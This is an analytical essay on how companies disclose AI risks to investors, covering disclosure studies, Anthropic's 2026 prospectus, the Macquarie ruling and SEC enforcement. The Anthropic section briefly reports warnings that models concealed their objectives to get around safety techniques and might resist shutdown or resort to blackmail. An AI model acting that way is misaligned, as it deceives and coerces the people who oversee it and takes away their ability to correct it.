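A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year a thousand times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 54 percent of system failures beforehand, compared with 62 percent in the real data. For social system harms, the figure was 29 percent in the shuffled data and 1 percent in the real data. Companies therefore disclosed system failures only slightly more often than chance would predict, and the much stronger result is that they almost never disclosed social harms. The same pattern appears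 within single companies, such as Alphabet, which had disclosed 66 percent of its system failures beforehand and none of its social system harms.

The size of the gap depends on how finely one sorts the risks. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98 to 58 percent, compared with 33 percent for system failures. They prefer the finer types because, in the broad categories, a warning about a chatbot's mistakes would count as disclosing harm to the press. That is reasonable, but a reader who would accept such a warning as disclosure will see a smaller gap.

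The standard for counting an incident as disclosed is also generous to the companies. In a sample of 94 incidents counted as disclosed, the filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but only in general terms in 43 of those. One passage that counted was Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed."

The disclosures also show little foresight. There were 972 cases in which a company first mentioned a type of AI risk, and 94 percent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6 percent followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most companies seem to have added AI risks when others did, and they seldom updated the text afterward. Just 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk factors to mention the incident's technology, product or harm. The new text still reduced the share of incidents whose type companies never disclosed, from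 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but social system harms stayed almost entirely absent from the disclosures.

The coding looks sound, though the checks on it were small. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents (Cohen's kappa of 0.92) and 100 filing passages (0.89), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The same developer made both models, so they may share some mistakes. The databases favour large companies in English-speaking countries, and the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

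A more basic limit is that the researchers knew what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. A company may have left out an incident because it cost the company nothing, as critics of financial materiality would expect, or it may have lost money and broken the rules by not disclosing it. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because companies disclose more where victims can sue. They also looked only at risk factors. Companies probably discuss fewer of these risks in the MD&A, where the threshold for disclosure is higher, but nobody has counted.

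Their preferred remedy is to let public authorities make harms expensive, which would make them material to investors too. The UK regulator Ofcom can already fine online services up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent for prohibited uses. Because these limits grow with a company's revenue, a maximum fine would matter even to Amazon's investors. But the possibility of a fine would affect disclosure only if the harm broke a specific rule and the company thought a large fine likely.

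### The risks that experts fear and companies leave out

Companies can also discuss risk outside SEC filings. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports, AI policies and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant.

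Among the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent. Among the top 100, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination and 35 percent acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. Four companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, that could allow an AI system to cause mass harm. None acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, or that competition between developers might lead them to neglect safety.

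The researchers compared these figures with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts, who had rated the same 24 risks over three survey rounds. Three of the five risks that the experts considered most severe were among those that companies acknowledged least. Across all 24 risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). With so few risks, a moderate relationship in either direction is possible, so the result supports only the claim that companies do not clearly talk more about the worst risks.

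Two other comparisons are more relevant to financial materiality. The experts had rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk and how responsible each kind of company was for dealing with it. Among the top 100, the percentage of companies that acknowledged a risk was 7.4 points higher for each one-point rise on the five-point vulnerability scale. Responsibility made no apparent difference. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Companies thus acknowledged risks to themselves more than risks the experts thought they should prevent.

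Expert ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and some of the risks have never materialised. The study omits the best-known private developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, because the researchers chose companies by stock market value in December 2025. A company may also manage a risk carefully without mentioning it in public. Even so, two research teams using different documents reached similar results, although both relied on the same list of 24 risks.

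### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further than any of those companies when it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But the SEC's test for what the filing must disclose is still whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important.

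#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. In passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could do large-scale harm without human intervention. It reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions might decline. It told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

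CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company described models that might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic also cited a real case: in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using one of its tools to try to break into about 30 organisations. Very few of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied reported an incident of their own.

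Under financial materiality, harm to the public belongs in Anthropic's filing because of what it could do to the company. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business". It also warned that an accident at another developer could cause a public backlash that would hurt Anthropic.

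Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code. This is a known trend, not just a possible risk, so it may belong in the MD&A as well as the risk factors.

Anthropic was far more precise about money than about catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company left its table of contractual obligations blank in the October filing and filled it in on 2 November, with a total of $895.4 billion. The company also gave a range of $150 billion to $175 billion for payments under arrangements with no fixed amount. The warnings about catastrophe that journalists quoted included no figures, surely in part because nobody knows them. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. That is a personal estimate about AI in general rather than Anthropic's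 products.

#### What the critics found missing

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the company described how AI could harm its shareholders but left out how its products could harm everyone else. He found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using, and he wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. Several of his examples weaken his case because he doesn't link them to Anthropic, including a fraud algorithm in the Netherlands that flagged innocent people and traumatic labelling work in Kenya. He also checked the filing against a register of AI harms that he runs.

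The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic understated the danger even to its investors. In thezvi's view, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats the problem of controlling the company's models as an ordinary technical one so that Anthropic sounds like a normal business. This judgement is partly about tone, and other readers could find plenty in the 93 pages to support the opposite impression. But length does not guarantee candour, and the *TSC* court had already warned that a long document can hide what matters.

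thezvi also makes a remark about Anthropic's bonds that exposes a limit of the reasonable investor test. If AI kills everyone, the shares and the bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain gains nothing by weighing human extinction, because it would wipe out both investments. Judged strictly by its effect on the decision to buy, sell or hold, the worst outcome in the filing is close to immaterial. A smaller catastrophe, one that ruined Anthropic and left the supermarket standing, would be highly material.

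Anthropic may also have had reasons to say less. According to Chakravorti, the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risks might be used against it in court.

#### After the listing

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They opened at $111.50, compared with an offer price of $83, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors may have thought the risks were remote, already known, or worth taking.

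At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose at most $1.1 trillion, and the other $3.9 trillion would fall on people who owned no shares. The company could cover a larger share of the damage from a smaller disaster. The experts in the survey that Saeri and colleagues used counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Whether anyone could make it pay would depend on the courts and on whether the victims could trace the harm to Anthropic.

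### The SEC's plans for risk disclosure

Under Atkins, the SEC is moving further towards financial materiality as its only standard. He has said that the agency should base its disclosure requirements on financial materiality, and he has declined to adopt separate rules for AI. Saeri and colleagues note that the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee had found companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" in 2025.

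There is a serious case for a single standard. Congress set up the SEC to protect investors, and its staff know more about accounts than about public health or the press. A manager who writes only for investors doesn't have to weigh the conflicting interests of everyone the company affects. Each new audience also makes disclosures longer. But outsiders may have no other source of information. Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

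Atkins has also floated two ideas for shortening risk factors. One is a standard list of risks that most companies face, which companies would no longer have to write out themselves. The other is a safe harbor that would protect companies from liability for omitting certain widely known risks.

A standard list could make filings more informative. If it included a sentence such as "AI algorithms may be flawed", Microsoft could drop that sentence, and investors would notice more easily when a company described a problem of its own. But the SEC would have to decide which AI risks are common to most companies, and a company with unusual exposure might treat the list as permission to say nothing more. Similarly, by making companies less afraid of lawsuits, the safe harbor would probably reduce padding but also reduce the pressure to disclose a widely known risk that is severe for a particular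 company.

Neither idea would extend disclosure to harms that cost a company nothing. Both would mainly affect Item 105, and companies would still have to discuss known trends under Item 303 unless the SEC changed that rule too. Atkins presented them as ideas, not as rule text, so Anthropic's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027 under current deadlines, will probably have to meet both items as they stand.

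## Silence, half-truths and the suits investors can still bring

If Anthropic had left a known trend out of its prospectus, people who bought shares in the offering could have sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving intent to deceive. If its first annual report omits the same trend, *Macquarie* bars shareholders from suing under Rule 10b-5(b) over the omission alone.

### How the appeals courts came to disagree

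Moab alleged that Macquarie had hidden from investors that No. 6 fuel oil was its storage subsidiary's largest single product, and that the sulfur cap amounted to a "near-cataclysmic ban" on most uses of the fuel. The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2021, finding that Moab had not identified an uncertainty that Macquarie should have disclosed or the filing that should have contained it.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived the suit in 2022. It reasoned that a company must disclose a fact if a statute or regulation requires it, or if the company has spoken about a subject and leaving the fact out would tell only part of the truth. The court thought Moab had a plausible case on both grounds. Under its precedents, a missing Item 303 disclosure could support a fraud suit by itself if the investors also proved scienter and the other elements of fraud.

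The Third Circuit and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had already rejected that approach in the American Home Products and NVIDIA cases. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Clarifies that Pure Omissions Under Item 303 of Reg. S-K*, the Eleventh Circuit had also rejected it, and no other appeals court agreed with the Second. Investors could therefore sue in New York over a silence that gave them no claim in California. The federal government took Moab's side in the Supreme Court.

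### The Court's reasoning

The Court ruled unanimously against Moab in April 2024, in an opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. She began with the text of Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids making false statements or leaving out a material fact needed "to make the statements made . . . not misleading". To apply the ban on omissions, a court must find a statement and then ask whether the missing fact makes it misleading, which it can't do if the company said nothing on the subject.

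Sotomayor then compared the rule with Section 11, which imposes liability for omitting from a registration statement a material fact "required to be stated therein". Congress therefore knew how to impose liability for silence, but neither it nor the SEC had put similar words into the antifraud provisions.

Moab responded that investors know Item 303 requires companies to report all known trends, so an MD&A that mentions none implies that there are none. On that view, omitting any known trend makes the MD&A a half-truth. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this would read "statements made" out of the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general disclosure requirement. It would also make Section 11's extra words redundant, because every missing required fact would already be a half-truth.

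Moon and Marks-Esterman, who represented Moab, remain unpersuaded by the Court's ruling. *'Envy of the World'* (2024) argues that if a parent asks a child what she had for dessert and she doesn't reply, the parent will rightly suspect an attempt to mislead. They have a point about how people interpret silence, since an investor who knows the rules will infer something, perhaps wrongly, from an MD&A without bad news. But the Court was deciding what the rule prohibits, and its reading fits the text better.

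Moab also warned that companies would gain "broad immunity" for fraudulently omitting what the law requires them to disclose. The Court answered that investors could still sue over half-truths and the SEC could still enforce Item 303. Moon and Marks-Esterman object that investors can sue a company for fraud if it discloses its known trends incompletely, but not if it omits them all. Former SEC officials had told the Court that the agency's limited resources made private suits a necessary supplement. For complete omissions, the Court's answer holds only to the extent that the SEC brings cases under Item 303.

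The Court declined to decide what counts as a statement, when a half-truth is misleading, and whether paragraphs (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which ban fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. These open questions helped Moab in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corp* (2024), where the Second Circuit dismissed only the claim based on pure omissions. It let Moab pursue its claims about half-truths, fraudulent schemes and Macquarie's November 2016 share offering. The order does not bind later panels, but it shows how much of a typical complaint can survive the Supreme Court's decision.

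### Three versions of the same report

The Court compared a pure omission to a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child who tells them he had dessert. Company reports are harder to classify, as three hypothetical versions of Macquarie's MD&A show. In each, the managers know that the sulfur cap will probably empty many of the company's tanks.

In one version, the managers report last year's revenue and costs accurately and write nothing about customers, fuel oil or regulation. This is a pure omission, because they have made no claim about whether the revenue will last. The company may have breached Item 303, but investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b).

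In another, the managers write, "Customers have contracted for 95 percent of our capacity and store a wide range of products with us." This is true, but a reader might conclude that the business doesn't depend on any one product, when a large share of the tanks hold No. 6 oil. A court could treat the statement as a half-truth or as a general remark with no close connection to the missing fact. The real Macquarie had talked about its customers, and in 2022 the Second Circuit held that it therefore had to give investors all the material facts about them.

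In the boldest version, the managers write, "Demand for our heavy-oil storage is strong, and long-term contracts make this revenue dependable." Even if demand is strong today, this is misleading if the managers know that the contracts expire just before the cap takes effect and don't say so. Investors could sue, but they would still have to prove scienter, reliance and loss.

A lawyer who wanted only to avoid private suits would therefore prefer the version with least information in it.

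### How closely the words must match the missing fact

Lower courts have had to decide cases like the one about the "wide range of products". At the Supreme Court hearing, Macquarie's lawyer argued that a statement is misleading only if the missing fact is similar to it in both subject and level of detail. Moab's lawyer argued that the two need only concern the same subject, broadly defined.

In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio and two other states, came close to Macquarie's position. Alliance Data had spun off a loyalty-card business, and investors complained of reassuring statements about its clients. According to Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026), the court held that a statement and an omitted fact cannot form a half-truth if they are at different "levels of generality", and must have a "reasonably close fit". Under that test, the remark about a wide range of products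 might be too general for omitting the share of No. 6 oil to make it a half-truth.

Other decisions are easier to reconcile. Katten's *The Post-Macquarie Securities Fraud by Omission Landscape* describes a suit against MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, whose investors argued that its overall performance figures were misleading because it had not disclosed compliance failures. An Illinois judge found no meaningful relation between the two subjects. But a California judge let investors sue Acadia Pharmaceuticals for presenting a clinical study favourably while omitting unfavourable findings.

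Amgen, a drug company, told investors that it was disputing "significant" and "substantial" amounts of tax but did not disclose that the tax authority was seeking billions of dollars. In September 2024 a New York judge let the investors' suit proceed because those words did not convey the size of the claim. A judge applying the Sixth Circuit's test might have found that the vague description and the precise figure were at different levels of generality.

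Investors can still win substantial settlements over half-truths. Investors in the food company Hain Celestial alleged that it made upbeat statements about sales while "channel stuffing", or inducing distributors to take more goods than they need. The court had to decide whether Hain's statements misled investors, not whether the sales practice was legal, as Nixon Peabody's *Second Circuit clarifies securities fraud pleading requirements for half-truths and scienter* (2025) explains. The Second Circuit revived the suit in September 2025, and Hain agreed to settle it for $35 million in June 2026, according to *In re The Hain Celestial Group Inc Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow.

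Companies can also defend themselves by showing that the missing facts were public. Apellis, which makes an eye drug, had said that doctors saw no cases of retinal vasculitis, a dangerous inflammation, in its clinical trials, but doctors reported cases among patients after the drug went on sale. Investors argued that the trials had not been designed to detect the condition. In August 2026 the First Circuit, in Boston, rejected the claim because the trial protocols were public and the company had followed them. A&O Shearman's *First Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action Against Pharmaceutical Company* (2026) adds that the judges left room for a future case in which the technical details were too complex for a reasonable investor to understand. An AI developer that reports reassuring test results could face a similar claim that its tests were unlikely to find the danger.

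Hurd and Texter (2025), who defend companies, say courts now use *Macquarie* to dismiss claims unrelated to Item 303 whenever investors cannot connect the missing fact to a particular statement. However, Katten reports that the number of new securities class actions did not fall sharply in the second half of 2024, probably because few complaints had relied on Item 303 alone. Both accounts rest on selected cases or a short period, so they are better evidence of how lawyers now argue than of how many good claims have disappeared.

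### Suits over offering documents

Under Section 11, buyers can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement or a half-truth, or omits a material fact that the rules require. Because the registration form for an initial public offering requires the information in Item 303, omitting a known trend can be grounds for a suit. Buyers do not have to prove scienter, and usually do not have to prove that they relied on the document. The company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the price to fall. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the offering, can avoid liability by showing that they were careful, but the company cannot.

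Section 11 sometimes covers periodic reports too. Established companies often sell new shares using a short registration statement that incorporates their annual and quarterly reports by reference. A trend missing from the annual report is then also missing from the registration statement.

The main obstacle is that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging, as the Supreme Court held in a 2023 case against the messaging company Slack. When Slack joined the stock market in 2019, 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones became available for sale at once, and buyers on the exchange could not tell which kind they had received. Macquarie's 2016 offering added shares to a market where older ones were already trading, so many buyers on the exchange would have had the same difficulty. Investors must also sue within a year of when they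 discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering.

#### The Robinhood case

The Supreme Court may soon narrow Section 11. Robinhood, which runs a share-trading app, went public in July 2021, and investors sued, alleging that it had disclosed its past results but not the materially different figures for its latest quarter. In *Sodha v. Golubowski* (2025), a divided Ninth Circuit panel revived parts of the suit without deciding whether Robinhood had broken the law.

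Courts disagree about how unusual new figures must be before a company has to disclose them. The First Circuit requires a company to disclose results from an unfinished quarter only if they are an "extreme departure" from past performance, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The Ninth Circuit majority rejected any special test and asked only whether the missing figures were material, as A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Vacates In Part Dismissal Of Proposed Securities Class Action* explains. The panel also held that Item 303 can cover a material change that has lasted only a short time, according to Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Holds Companies May Need to Disclose Intra-Period Financial Results* (2025).

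Robinhood (2026) argued that the ruling contradicts *Macquarie* because, under the part of Section 11 on misleading omissions, a court should first identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Supreme Court agreed on 13 November 2026 to hear the case, according to *Robinhood Markets, Inc. v. Sodha* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting review. Robinhood's argument seems right for that part of Section 11, which closely resembles Rule 10b-5(b). It does not help with the part about required facts, where the dispute is over what Item 303 required Robinhood to disclose before the quarter's results were due.

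#### Section 12

Section 12(a)(2) of the same statute lets buyers recover their money from whoever sold them securities through a misleading prospectus or oral statement. Like Section 11, it does not require proof of intent to defraud, but a seller can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care.

*Private Suits Based on Item 303 Violations Remain Viable Post-Macquarie* (Avan and Duenas, 2024) treats Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) as covering pure omissions. That is doubtful for Section 12(a)(2). It mentions omissions that make a statement misleading, in nearly the same words as Rule 10b-5(b), but not omissions of required facts. If courts read it as the Supreme Court read Rule 10b-5(b), it covers only lies and half-truths.

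Section 12(a)(2) may help investors even when the omitted fact is publicly available. A real estate firm did not tell buyers that the SEC had directed it to remove information from its offering materials, although the SEC's letter was in a public file. The Ninth Circuit still allowed the claim, according to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Reinstates Putative Class Action Against Real Estate Syndicator*. The section bars claims by buyers who knew the truth, but a buyer who could have found the letter did not necessarily know about it.

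### Suits over filed reports

Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act seems well suited to suits over misleading annual reports. It lets investors sue if they bought or sold a security in reliance on a false or misleading statement in a document filed with the SEC, at a price that the statement affected. Investors do not have to prove scienter, but a defendant can avoid liability by proving that he acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false or misleading.

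Investors rarely use Section 18 because each of them must have actually relied on the filing. In a Rule 10b-5 class action, *Basic* usually lets a court presume that everyone relied on the market price, and that the price reflected the company's public statements. Section 18 has no such presumption, so it mainly suits large funds whose analysts read the filings. A court can also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, and SEC rules exclude the financial information in quarterly reports from Section 18 liability.

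Section 18 probably gives the victims of a pure omission no right to sue. It refers to a "statement" that was false or misleading, so a court would have good reason to follow *Macquarie*.

### Protection for predictions

A company that discusses a trend often has to make a prediction, and investors may sue if the prediction is wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, including those in the MD&A. In a private suit, the safe harbor protects a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

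The safe harbor would probably have protected Macquarie if it had written "we expect storage revenue to fall by 5 to 10 percent as the sulfur cap takes effect, though the fall could be larger if customers leave early" and revenue had then fallen by 30 percent. The safe harbor would not protect a statement about the present, such as "our tanks are 95 percent full". Courts have also rejected warnings that something might happen when the company knew it already had.

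A company can therefore largely avoid private suits over a trend by staying completely silent about it in its periodic reports or by discussing the future with careful warnings. This weakens the complaint that the law now rewards silence, because an honest forecast is also fairly safe. But a useful description of a trend must also include present facts, such as how much No. 6 oil is in the company's tanks, and the safe harbor doesn't cover those.

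The statute limits this safe harbor to private suits, so the SEC can bring a case over a forecast even when investors cannot. An older SEC rule protects forecasts in filings even from the agency, but only if the company had a reasonable basis for them and made them in good faith. Warnings alone do not satisfy that rule if the company had no reason to believe the forecast.

The 1995 safe harbor also excludes initial public offerings and forecasts in financial statements. Anthropic therefore could not rely on it for the predictions in its prospectus, though judges have developed a narrower doctrine that protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. Once Anthropic is listed, the safe harbor can protect forecasts in its periodic reports.

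### Arbitration instead of class actions

All these suits require that investors can go to court, and most require that they can sue as a class. Suppose 100,000 investors each lose $500 because of a half-truth. Together they have lost $50 million, enough to justify spending $2 million on lawyers and experts. If the company's bylaws require each investor to bring a separate claim before a private arbitrator, it would not make sense for any of them to spend that much to recover $500. A pension fund that had lost $20 million might still go ahead, but its award would normally compensate only the fund.

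The Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that investors can bind themselves to arbitrate securities claims against their brokers. In 2013 it also enforced a ban on class arbitration, although the merchants who had agreed to it could not afford to bring their claims individually. These decisions did not settle whether a listed company could impose the same terms on its shareholders through its charter or bylaws.

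For years the SEC's staff discouraged companies from using arbitration clauses. Companies going public normally ask the SEC to declare their registration statements effective on a chosen date, and the staff could withhold that approval. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped an arbitration clause from its planned offering after the staff objected.

On 17 September 2025 the SEC voted three to one to end this practice. Under its new policy, a mandatory arbitration clause does not affect whether the agency will approve the requested date, and the staff instead checks that the company has adequately disclosed the clause. The majority reasoned that the federal securities laws do not override the Federal Arbitration Act, which tells courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw dissented, objecting that the policy would deprive shareholders of the ability to sue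 together.

State law is now the main obstacle. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, amended its corporation law shortly before the vote. A company that limits where shareholders can bring claims about its business must now leave them at least one court in Delaware. Many lawyers read this as prohibiting mandatory arbitration of securities claims, though a company could argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it. Companies incorporated elsewhere may have more freedom, but in 2019 the SEC's staff let Johnson & Johnson keep an arbitration proposal off its ballot after New Jersey's attorney general advised that the plan would violate state law.

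If such clauses spread, they could leave more enforcement to the SEC than *Macquarie* did, because they could stop class actions over lies and half-truths as well as silence. The clauses would not bind the SEC, which is not a party to a company's bylaws.

### Who can sue, and over what

The table applies where no arbitration clause prevents the shareholders from suing in court. In each case, the fact at issue must be material.

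| Duty | Document | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose known trends (Item 303) | Annual and quarterly reports | The SEC only | The company left out a trend that it had to disclose; no intent needed |
| Do not deceive investors (Rule 10b-5(b)) | Any public statement | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold | A lie or half-truth, and scienter; investors must also prove reliance and loss |
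| Make the registration statement accurate and complete (Section 11) | Registration statement, including reports it incorporates | Buyers who can trace their shares to it | A lie, a half-truth or a missing required fact; no scienter |
| Do not sell through misleading offering materials (Section 12(a)(2)) | Prospectus or oral statement in a public offering | Buyers, against whoever sold to them | A lie or half-truth; no scienter, but the seller can prove reasonable care |
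| Do not mislead in filed reports (Section 18) | Documents filed with the SEC, except the financial information in quarterly reports | Investors who relied on the filing | A misleading statement, actual reliance, an effect on the price and a loss; the defendant can prove good faith and lack of knowledge |

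## How regulators enforce the duty by themselves

When a company leaves a known trend out of an ordinary periodic report, the SEC has to notice the omission, find out what management knew, and then negotiate a settlement or persuade a court. Suppose the mining company's managers read the engineers' report on the weak dam and could not rule out a failure, but left the dam out of the MD&A in one annual report and the next three quarterly reports.

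### From the filing to the settlement

Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance review filings every three years, as the law requires, and send a comment letter when something looks wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who finds no mention of a dam has no reason to ask about one, but she might notice that maintenance costs rose by a third and ask whether management expects that to continue. After a few rounds of letters, the company might promise a fuller explanation next year.

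Most problems the staff find end at this stage. *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement* (Hutton, Shu and Zheng) quotes Robert Bayless, a former chief accountant of the division, as saying that only "the most egregious and obvious" accounting errors led to action by the SEC's separate Division of Enforcement.

Comment letters also help private investors. The SEC has published them with the companies' replies since May 2005, and Hutton and colleagues compared the periods before and after this change. Before the change, companies that gave more money to political campaigns were less likely to receive a letter. Afterwards they were more likely to receive one, and so were companies that later had to correct their accounts. Investors who sued after the SEC released the relevant letters had fewer cases dismissed early and received larger settlements than those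 who sued before the release.

The researchers also found that investors' suits had not come to match the SEC's confidential investigations more closely. A closer match would have suggested some wider change at the agency, so publication is a plausible cause, although investors who wait for the letters may be more careful and have better cases. The letters help only investors who have a claim, and the mining company's shareholders would probably have none if the company had said nothing about its dams.

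The missing dam is more likely to reach the Division of Enforcement through a tip. Hutton and colleagues believe that most of the division's work starts that way, and the people who know what a filing omits usually work for the company. Under a program Congress created in 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The year before, it awarded $60 million to 48 people.

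An engineer who reported the dam might still receive no award. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, cites Cornerstone Research and New York University, which track SEC cases against public companies and their subsidiaries. The median settlement in those cases fell from $4 million in fiscal 2025 to $1 million in fiscal 2026. About half of the 2026 settlements were therefore too small to earn a whistleblower an award, unless other cases over the same facts raised the total.

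After a tip, the SEC's enforcement staff can ask the company for documents informally, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. Since March 2025, only the commissioners have been able to grant one. The staff would look for the engineers' report, emails about it and the minutes of any meeting where managers discussed it. They would have to work quickly, because the SEC generally has five years from each violation to seek a penalty, unless the company agrees to extend the deadline.

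If the staff decide to recommend charges, they normally send a Wells notice, which describes the likely charges and invites a written reply. Sony learned in December 1997 that the staff were considering a recommendation against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony May Face SEC Action Over Disclosure* (1998), and it settled eight months later. General Electric also received a notice before it settled, according to ThinkAdvisor's *GE Puts SEC Long-Term Care Insurance Probe Behind It* (2020).

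Under Atkins, companies have at least four weeks to reply, and staff are supposed to show them the main evidence. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, reported in its *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) that staff were still inconsistent about sharing it.

The commissioners then vote on whether to bring the case. Companies usually settle without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC issues the findings and sanctions in a single order. For decades the SEC barred settling companies from publicly denying the allegations, but it dropped that condition in fiscal 2026. If the mining company refused to settle, the SEC could sue it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the SEC must sue in federal court, where the defendant can have a jury, to obtain penalties for securities fraud. After that ruling, it is less clear whether the SEC can still use its own judges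 to impose penalties for incomplete reports.

### Charges that do not require intent

The mining company's silence would breach Section 13(a), the reporting provision of the Exchange Act. Separate rules under that section cover annual and quarterly reports. The SEC has to prove that management knew about the dam, but not that anyone was even careless.

Two related rules give the SEC more options. Rule 12b-20 requires a company to add any information needed to keep the required parts of a report from misleading readers. Rule 13a-15 lets the SEC add a charge for poor disclosure controls.

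The SEC can also charge an individual as "a cause" of a company's reporting violation if they should have known their conduct would contribute to it. In 1998 it used this provision against Sumio Sano, the Sony director who supervised the drafting of the company's press releases and MD&A. The SEC wrote in *In the Matter of Sony Corporation and Sumio Sano* (1998) that he "was or should have been aware" of the losses that Sony failed to explain.

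Section 17(a) of the Securities Act gives the SEC fraud charges that are easier to prove than those under Rule 10b-5. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but that negligence is enough under Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3). These provisions apply only when someone is offering or selling securities, but this barely limits their use against large listed companies. In its Under Armour and NVIDIA cases, the SEC met the requirement by pointing out that both companies had issued shares to their employees.

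However, Section 17(a)(2), like Section 12(a)(2), closely resembles Rule 10b-5(b), so a company could argue that it also excludes pure omissions. If the mining company's silence made none of its written statements misleading, the SEC would be safest relying on the reporting provisions alone, and that choice affects how much the company can be made to pay.

### How the SEC sets a penalty

Since 1990, Congress has set maximum penalties in three tiers, which rise with inflation. In 2025 the maximum for a company was roughly $118,000 per violation, $591,000 if the violation involved fraud or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement, and $1.18 million if such a violation also caused substantial losses or a significant risk of them. In court, the SEC can instead ask for the amount the company gained by breaking the law.

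If a court counted each of the mining company's four reports as one violation, it could impose a penalty of at most about $470,000 for an honest but careless mistake by the managers, however much shareholders had lost. The limit would be about $4.7 million if the managers had recklessly ignored Item 303 and shareholders had suffered substantial losses. The company might have saved $400 million by putting off the repair, but the SEC would struggle to show that the company gained that money by keeping quiet about the dam.

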